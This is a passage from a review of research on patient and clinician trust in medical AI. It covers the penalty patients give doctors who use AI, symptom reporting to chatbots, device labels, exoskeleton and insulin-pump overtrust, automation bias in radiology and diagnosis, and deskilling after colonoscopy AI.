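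In a newer experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this effect the "AI-use penalty". In November 2025, they showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for three invented family doctors. Half of the advertisements stated that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and half stated that it never did. The table converts the test statistics into approximate standard deviations.

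| Judgment | Effect of stating AI use |
|---|---|
| Would follow the doctor's treatment plan | −0.57 |
| Would choose the doctor for the next appointment | −0.56 |
| Competence | −0.47 |
| Warmth, including trustworthiness | −0.39 |
| Amount they would pay | −0.22 |

The doctors' age, gender and race made little difference to the penalty. Because Reis and colleagues compared AI use with a promise never to use it, their figures probably overstate what a doctor would lose by disclosing AI use instead of not mentioning it. But in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 1,276 American adults also rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if an advertisement mentioned AI than if it didn't, according to the Rural Health Info Center's *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests* (2025).

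The penalty was larger among people under 45 on almost every measure. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and so are more aware of its limits. But they had not planned this analysis, and Chen and Cui found a similar aversion at all ages. Chen and Cui also found a smaller gap among people who used AI more often, which counts against the idea that knowing AI better makes people more wary of it.

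None of these people learned whether AI made the doctor better or worse at the job, so their lower trust can't be called undertrust. It would be undertrust if the doctor diagnosed more accurately with AI, but well calibrated if the doctor had started copying a chatbot's mistakes. The second possibility was easier to imagine in 2024, when Chen and Cui named ChatGPT as their example, than it is with today's much stronger models.

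### What the AI does in the consultation

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany that described in more detail how a doctor uses AI, which an advertisement does not show. Participants imagined being the patient in four visits to an eye doctor: a check for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a follow-up for glaucoma, and an estimate of disease risk from retinal images. In every story the doctor made the final diagnosis.

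The first experiment, with 489 people, compared three doctors: one who used no AI, one whose AI highlighted features in the images, and one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decision was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. People also found the doctor less trustworthy when the AI suggested a diagnosis. Their willingness to follow the advice hardly changed. It was 5.62 with highlighting and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance.

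In answers to open questions, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. Several wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis first and look at the AI's afterwards. Schaffernak and colleagues therefore varied the order in a second experiment, with 570 people.

| AI support | When the doctor sees the AI's output | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
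| None | – | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlights features | With the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlights features | After judging alone | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggests a diagnosis | With the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggests a diagnosis | After judging alone | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis again lowered trust when the doctor saw it with the images. When the doctor judged first, trust no longer differed measurably between the two kinds of AI. Highlighting raised trust above the level without AI, which it had not clearly done in the first experiment. Patients don't seem to object to AI as such, at least in an eye clinic.

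This time people were also less willing to follow the advice when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis with the images (5.38) than when the AI only highlighted features (5.89). But none of the four kinds of AI support differed measurably from no AI on this question. Every story ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, and following such advice can feel like the safe choice even to a patient who doubts it. An all-clear would be a harder test, because a patient who distrusts it may seek a second opinion.

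The German participants' preference for a doctor who judges first has some basis in evidence. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues described earlier, deciding first improved how much people relied on the AI overall, but not their choice of which predictions to follow. It is unknown whether the participants' preference was too strong or too weak, because the stories never revealed whether the doctor or the AI was correct.

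The participants were also about 25 years old on average, and most were employees studying part-time. Glaucoma and diabetic eye disease mainly affect older people, whose response to a real diagnosis could be quite different.

### Uniqueness neglect

One reason patients give for preferring a human is that a machine will treat them like everyone else. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this concern uniqueness neglect, the belief that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's own characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

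The second of these results helps show whether the concern is justified. AI can do worse for some patients than for others, such as when its developers had little data on people like them. But it can't do worse than its average for every patient. If people accept a system for others and reject it for themselves, many of them must be overestimating how badly it would do in their own case.

Human oversight doesn't always remove the concern. The German participants rated how much the provider would neglect their unique circumstances. In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.93 without AI, 3.07 when the doctor judged the images first, and 3.46 when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis with the images. A doctor made the final decision in both AI conditions, so people apparently also cared how independently the doctor had reached it. The first experiment gave weaker evidence of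 this effect, which disappeared when the analysis included people who had misremembered how the doctor used AI.

Longoni and colleagues also found that people choosing between two human providers paid close attention to which one performed better, but paid less attention to the difference when one of the two was an AI. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust in medical AI had poorer resolution than their trust in doctors.

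They still considered performance, however. In one experiment, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy came a close second, and price mattered much less. This ranking depends on the options offered, since accuracy varied by only 6 percentage points and a wider range would have given it more influence.

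Pezzo and Beckstead argued in a commentary that people preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. In their view, people weigh the type of provider against other considerations, so a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh their preference for a human.

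Preferences also varied widely in the experiment on accuracy and price. The non-human provider had an average value of about −30 relative to the human one, with a standard deviation of 52. If people's values followed a bell curve, about 28% of them preferred the non-human provider, other things being equal. The experiment described this provider as "robotic", a word associated with much stronger aversion than "system" in the consumer meta-analysis discussed earlier.

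### Symptom reports for a chatbot

A patient's expectations can also change how well a system performs. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms. Some believed that an AI chatbot would read their reports, and others that a doctor would. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the person needed care, and they were shorter, averaging 229 characters instead of 256. The same drop in quality appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

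The researchers think uniqueness neglect is a likely cause, along with doubts about the chatbot's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. Habit could also explain the result, since people used to typing short searches may write tersely to any machine, however much they trust it. Some may also expect a chatbot to ask for whatever it needs. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about who would read their reports changed what they wrote, but it doesn't show that low trust was the reason.

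If low trust does play a part, calibration becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot judges urgency correctly for 90% of detailed reports and 80% of sketchy ones. A patient who expects 80% accuracy and so leaves out details gets 80%, while one who expects 90% and writes a full report gets 90%. Both have perfectly calibrated trust, but the second gets better care. Comparing trust with accuracy would not reveal that the first patient's low expectations contributed to the lower accuracy.

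Real conversations with chatbots have the same weakness. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes a test in which participants sometimes left out information and the chatbots sometimes misunderstood key details. The chatbots often mentioned the relevant diagnosis at some point, but participants did not always notice it or remember it in their final answer. Even a stronger model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions, but it can ask about symptoms. The Würzburg team recommends that chatbots request missing details and show users an example of a good report.

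### Eight facts about a heart watch

When patients use a device directly, its maker can give them facts about it on a label. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested which facts matter in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. The researchers, led from the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, recruited 340 people who had visited a primary care or heart doctor in the previous three years. They showed them labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that used AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often very fast heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

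In the first experiment, each person compared 16 pairs of labels and picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table gives the change in the chance of being picked, in percentage points.

| Fact on the label | Trusted more | More likely to use |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a regulator (stated or left out) | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy (high or low) | 16.6 | 14.9 |
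| Results checked by the patient's health care provider (stated or left out) | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care (stated or left out) | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing (opt-in or opt-out) | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsed by medical experts (stated or left out) | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation (external or internal) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks (proactive or reactive) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The effects of safety checks could easily be due to chance. Validation had only a small effect, although external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the group its developers worked with, gives a better idea of whether the stated accuracy will hold for new patients. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such facts are too abstract for people to connect with their own care. Participants may also have assumed that basic protections were in place, because the instructions said their own health care provider had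 recommended the device.

In the second experiment, people rated four labels one at a time. High accuracy and expert endorsement increased agreement with the statement "I would trust the results from this AI device." Regulatory approval, high accuracy and a provider's oversight increased people's intention to use it. Approval and oversight also made them less inclined to seek a second opinion. The analysis adjusted for how credible people found each label. Because several of these facts raised credibility, the adjusted effects may understate the facts' total effect.

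Of the eight facts, only accuracy allows a direct test of whether trust follows trustworthiness. A label that raises trust whatever performance it reports does not calibrate that trust. People did trust the device less when its stated accuracy was low than when it was high, as they should. But every label stated an accuracy level, so it's unclear how people would have reacted to a label without one. Compared with no figure, a low figure may have lowered trust, or it may have raised it by looking honest and precise.

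A response in the right direction may also be too small. Like Ana in the earlier example, someone could prefer the more accurate watch and still expect too much of it. We also can't tell from the results whether approval led people to overlook low accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues report the average effect of each fact rather than the effects of particular combinations.

Even a reader who took the labels' figures exactly as stated could misjudge an alert. The labels gave the watch's accuracy separately for people with atrial fibrillation and people without it. A wearer who gets an alert needs to know the chance that it is true, which was far lower for the watch in the first section.

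Participants' other answers suggest sensible caution. People agreed that they would trust the device's results in about 71% of ratings and that they would seek a second opinion in 63%, so they must have agreed with both in at least a third of ratings. This combination is good for a watch whose alerts are often false, because it leads the wearer to take an alert seriously and get a proper heart recording.

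High accuracy raised the chance of trusting a device by 22 points among people with high health literacy (the ability to read and understand health information), but by only 11 points among those with low health literacy. A provider's oversight mattered most to people aged 55 and over. More than three-quarters of the participants had a university degree, so the general public may respond less to accuracy than these averages imply.

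### Devices that act on the body

A powered limb or an insulin pump acts before its user can check anything, so misplaced trust can lead directly to a fall or a wrong dose. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2018) describes two forms of overtrust in such devices. People may accept a risk because they think a robot can do something it can't, or accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. The paper's example of the first is a parent who lets a child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, believing it will prevent a fall.

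In a January 2017 survey of 97 parents of children with movement disabilities, one question was how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton. About 53% would typically trust the child, 9% would trust the child completely, and 16% were somewhat or very concerned. The rest had some concern but would also trust the child. Fifty-nine parents expected a child to try running in an exoskeleton, 27 expected climbing and 16 expected jumping. At the time, one leading manufacturer warned that its devices were not meant for sports or stairs.

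The 62% figure is weak evidence of overtrust in exoskeletons. The question was about trust in the child, as Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge, and a parent may have thought of a sensible child who would avoid the stairs. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited it through Facebook groups and had enough answers within two days, though they had expected to need weeks. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, and three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, an expensive device found mainly in clinics.

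Clinicians were more worried. In a similar survey later that year, 57% of 78 clinicians who treated children with movement disabilities were somewhat or very concerned that a child might not use an exoskeleton safely outside the clinic. Their question did not mention stairs or any other specific risk, so the two groups' answers aren't strictly comparable. Nobody compared either group's answers with how often children fell, so the parents could be too trusting, the clinicians too wary, or both.

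Experience with exoskeletons was associated with higher trust among parents but not among clinicians. On a scale from 1 to 5, parents whose child had used an exoskeleton averaged 3.8, compared with 2.8 for other parents. Clinicians who had worked with such children averaged 2.5 and those who hadn't averaged 2.3, too close to establish a difference. Parents may have gained trust from seeing the device work under supervision, which reveals little about how well it would work at home. Alternatively, parents who already trusted the technology may have been more willing to let their child try it.

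A wearer's own experience could correct overtrust, but how well depends on which errors they can notice. Someone with a powered artificial knee feels a mistimed step immediately. If they take 3,000 steps a day and the knee mistimes one step in 1,000, they will feel about three errors a day, and their expectations should soon match its performance. If it fails once in a million steps, they have a 76% chance of experiencing no failures in the first three months. Although the knee would fail about once a year, possibly on a staircase, they could easily come to regard it as perfect.

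After a failure, trust may also recover too slowly or too fast. Trust recovered quickly in the driving simulator described earlier, but the malfunction there was harmless. A wearer who has been hurt in a fall may keep a hand on the rail long after an engineer has fixed the fault. To judge whether that is undertrust, a researcher would need to know both how the wearer felt about the repaired knee and how likely it was to fail again.

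Errors in an automated insulin pump are harder to recognise. The pump adjusts the dose according to a glucose sensor, but insulin takes hours to have its full effect, and meals, exercise and illness also change blood sugar. A wearer may blame the pump for a drop in blood sugar caused by a long walk, and so trust it too little, or blame lunch for the effect of a bad dose, and so go on trusting the pump too much.

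Pumps are attractive for measuring reliance because they can record what wearers do. The simplest measures are how often wearers override a dose and how many return to manual control, but neither is a measure of trust. Suppose 30 of 100 wearers give up automatic dosing within a year, 20 because of skin irritation or alarms at night and 10 because they disagree with the doses. Only the 10 who disagree may have trusted the dosing too little, and their disagreement may be justified.

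A wearer who overrides an insulin pump's dose may have information the pump lacks, such as a plan to go running in half an hour. To judge whether the override was appropriate, a researcher has to know what would have happened with the pump's dose. The body receives only one of the two doses, so the researcher has to estimate the other outcome with a model of how the person's blood sugar responds, and the accuracy of the judgment depends on that model.

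### The experiment that is missing

The most direct way to learn how disclosure affects wearers would be to give people the same working device, tell only some of them that AI controls it, and measure how much they rely on it. No one seems to have run this experiment with a medical device. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

| Study | Working device | Varied what people heard about AI | Measured behaviour |
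|---|---|---|---|
| Villa and colleagues' card game | No, a sham | Yes | Yes, risk-taking |
| Von Felten and colleagues' computer mouse | Yes, but without AI | Yes | Speed and accuracy, not reliance |
| Zhu and colleagues' heart watch | No, imaginary | No, every label mentioned AI | No, only choices between labels and intentions |
| Borenstein and colleagues' exoskeleton survey | No | No | No |

The card game and the mouse experiment found no average change in behaviour, but people who wear a real device might still change theirs. The card players risked only points, and their session was short. Someone with a new pump might check their blood sugar less often for months because they believe an AI is monitoring it, or they might refuse to leave automatic mode on overnight.

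The penalty for doctors who use AI doesn't show how wearers would respond to AI in a pump either. Patients who think less of a doctor for using AI may suspect the doctor of avoiding work. That suspicion doesn't apply to a pump, and its wearer already knows that a machine sets the dose. The relevant comparison is therefore between "AI" and "automatic", not between AI and a person.

Zhu and colleagues chose an imaginary watch partly for an ethical reason, since giving different patients different performance figures for the same real device would mean deceiving some of them. Some designs avoid this problem. For example, two leaflets for the same pump could both be true if one described it as an automatic system and the other as an automatic system that uses AI.

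### What patients say and what they do

Only one in four Americans are comfortable with doctors using AI, according to *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, October 2026).

Many patients don't know whether their doctor uses AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 16% said that a health care provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had, and 46% didn't know. Yet the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

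The two figures measure different things. As Ashoo points out, the 81% consists of 72% who reported at least one of 17 uses and 9% who weren't sure which ones their practice had. Doctors who use AI also may not use it for every patient. Still, many patients have probably received care that involved AI without realising it, so they can't adjust their trust to account for it. If doctors, like the people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it, many of them risk the larger loss of trust.

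Not every patient wants to be told when a doctor uses AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't concern the customer. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The first patient relies on the doctor to judge the software, which is reasonable only if the doctor judges it well.

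People also use AI for health questions on their own. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* reports that KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of patients used AI to find health information in 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. In a separate survey of 1,250 insured adults in August 2026, 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor.

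In a KFF survey of 1,343 adults in March 2026, 67% were not convinced that AI chatbots give reliable health information, according to TechTarget's *42% of patients using AI for health don't follow up*. This figure and the 29% who use chatbots for health add up to less than 100%, so they don't prove that the two groups overlap. Doubt and use may both be common partly because some people doubt chatbots while others use them. Opinions also differed among people who had used a chatbot for their health.

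The same survey found that 42% of those who used AI to learn about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Some may have relied on the chatbot too much, while others may have had a minor question and got a good answer. Among users, 65% said a major reason for using AI was to get an immediate answer, 19% said the cost of care and 18% the lack of appointments. For someone who can't afford a visit, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all, so using one they only half trust can be sensible.

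Patients who consult both a chatbot and a doctor mostly give the doctor's opinion more weight. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients tended to trust their physician more when the AI agreed, and often treated the agreement as independent confirmation. When the two disagreed, patients rarely sided with the AI, and most asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the patient gave both the same incomplete account, since an omitted symptom can mislead both.

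## How do clinicians use the output of AI devices?

Patients depend on clinicians to catch an AI device's mistakes and to act on its correct output. Researchers test how well clinicians do this by giving them AI output that is wrong in some cases. They either plant the errors or pick cases that a real system got wrong. Clinicians accept many of the wrong suggestions and dismiss many of the correct ones.

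### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from AI (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

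| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and include no unaided readings, so they don't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion.

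In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with real AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

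Without the software, inexperienced radiologists were certain that 63% of these vessels were harmless. With it, they were certain of only 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings instead of 9. Moderately experienced radiologists changed less (from 60% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance), and very experienced ones stayed at 63%.

The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software, finding all the aneurysms with it but only 69% without it. Kim and colleagues had picked scans on which the software performed well apart from false alarms, so it missed few aneurysms, if any. Many of the radiologists assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little and worried little about what it might overlook.

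*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers find cancers that AI misses. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI (10 of 14) and 39% with it (5 or 6 of 14).

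The readers handled the AI's false alarms better. On another 14 mammograms, the AI had marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with its help, compared with 21% alone. Low scores on the AI's marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when they read alone, but only two did with the AI.

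Everyone read without the AI first, so the order may explain some of the change. The eye-tracking results don't fully explain the missed cancers. On these cases, readers fixed their gaze 0.47 times a second without the AI and 0.44 times with it, a drop of only 6%. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Clinicians can over-rely on AI and still perform much better with it overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers accepted 70% of its misses and about three-quarters of its false alarms. Yet the AI raised their score for telling normal from abnormal findings from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

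### Wrong diagnoses from language models

A radiologist can check a mark by looking at that part of the image, but checking a diagnosis from a language model can take as much reasoning as making one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out a trial to measure how doctors respond when a language model's advice is wrong, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

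Doctors offered unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If the errors harmed only the three cases that contained them, doctors scored about 23 points lower on each. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. All the doctors had taken the course, so the training may have helped without preventing the problem.

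Doctors can be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Results are more favourable in studies where the AI's errors occur naturally. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 led radiologists to change 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 of them correctly and 24 wrongly. If each wrong change replaced a correct diagnosis, accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. Junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses and senior ones 21%.

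*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of this gain. Less experienced doctors therefore seem to benefit most from good advice and to be harmed most by bad advice.

### Correct findings that clinicians dismiss

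An accurate AI system may barely help doctors if they don't use its output. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The best models are now far better than GPT-4, so doctors who use them in the same way could be missing out on even more help.

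Dismissal is easier to see in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*. Intussusception is an emergency, mostly in young children, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI detected 81.7% of cases from X-rays. Three radiologists detected 49.7% without the AI and 47.6% with it. Even if the AI had also detected every case they found with its help, they must have dismissed at least 42% of its correct findings.

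The clinicians did use the AI to rule the condition out. The share of unaffected children whom they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93%, mostly because one radiologist, who had raised many false alarms when working alone, raised fewer with the AI. In signal detection terms, they became better at telling affected from unaffected children (d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.4) but also more reluctant to diagnose the condition. The AI's d′ was about 1.8, so they would have done better by always following it.

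Whether a clinician should defer to an AI when they disagree depends on the clinician's skill. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), from Singapore, counted how often radiologists and an AI were each right when they disagreed.

| Radiologists | Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 174 (55%) | 145 (45%) |
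| Senior residents | 380 | 238 (63%) | 142 (37%) |
| Junior residents | 838 | 560 (67%) | 278 (33%) |

In about 90% of the disagreements where the AI was right, the radiologist had missed a cancer. None of the three groups agreed measurably more with the AI after seeing its output, so they probably changed few of their answers. Always deferring to the AI would have corrected many errors by the junior residents, but given the consultants only a small net gain.

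Radiologists have more reason to override an AI when the patients are unusual. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with a disease that makes their bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 (88%). A radiologist acting alone would probably be right less often, because a view that most of the radiologists share is more likely to be correct than one person's.

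### Overridden alerts

Hospital alerts can be wrong far more often than the software in these reader studies. Sánchez describes an evaluation of a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily work out these rates themselves.

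Like a usage rate, an override rate alone doesn't show how well staff use alerts. With so many false alerts, the share of overrides that were justified doesn't show it either. Suppose two hospitals each get 100 alerts, 12 of them true, and staff at each dismiss 90. At the first, all 10 alerts that staff act on are true, so they ignore only 2 real cases, and 98% of their overrides are justified. At the second, all 10 are false, so staff ignore all 12 real cases and get no benefit from the alerts, yet 87% of their overrides are still justified.

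A low override rate is also hard to interpret. Sánchez points out that staff who almost never override a system may be accepting its output uncritically, but the system may also be accurate, or the software may give them no way to disagree. Sánchez therefore proposes studying override rates together with audits of patient outcomes. Clinicians' usual override patterns are listed in the same work as an open question for hospitals in Latin America.

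### Which workflow reduces errors?

The effect of AI also depends on when clinicians see its output and what they do with it. The table compares four arrangements, each with its own control. The tasks and measures differ, so readers can't rank the rows.

| How clinicians use the AI | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see its marks before the original brain scan | Aneurysms found | 88% | 97% |
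| Its risk score decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram | Cancers found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| It replaces the first of two mammogram readers | Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| It marks growths during a colonoscopy | Procedures that found an adenoma | 40.4% | 54.8% |

The first row comes from Kim and colleagues. Seeing the marks first also cut reading time by 24%, but it exposed inexperienced radiologists to the false alarms before they had formed their own view.

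The second row has the strongest evidence, from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no higher (1.55 per 1,000 with AI, compared with 1.76 without), which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss dangerous cancers more often. The AI also marked suspicious regions, so the trial doesn't show what sorting alone would achieve.

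*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), in the third row, found the opposite of automation bias. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy still fell because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

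Many experts recommend that clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on that answer. This is a breast radiologist's opinion, not a trial result. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, deciding first had mixed effects, though the task was predicting rearrests rather than reading scans.

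If the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had kept every finding from their unaided reading, they would still have caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. They would also have kept their false alarms on 79% of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output is therefore most useful if clinicians then review each disagreement instead of always keeping their first answer.

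Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanation formats with radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to such lists. Step-by-step reasoning may give readers more places to spot a mistake.

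A warning about a particular answer can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

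Unlike the general warnings discussed earlier, the traffic light could show doctors which answers to doubt. It may work less well in practice than in the study. The researchers had altered one model's answers, so there was no reason for the other three to make the same mistakes. Without such changes, language models often make the same mistakes as each other. If all four made the same mistake about a patient, the light could be green.

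### Does long use erode unaided skill?

Clinicians who get used to AI may also do worse without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

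The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation or a change in the kinds of patients could also explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

If doctors who use AI regularly become worse without it, earlier trials may have overstated how much AI helps, because they compared it with weakened unaided performance. Two trials that Sánchez reviews found gains of about 9 and 14 percentage points, so a 6-point loss would be large enough to matter, but only if the doctors in those trials had already become used to AI.

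Readers of the study disagreed about what the fall meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, because the AI was checking for growths. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI. They think doctors may come to look for the AI's marks instead of growths.

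A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
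|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between earlier and later patients, the inexperienced doctors showed almost no lasting gain. Without the adjustment, they seemed to keep part of their gain, but their later patients were older and more often had symptoms.

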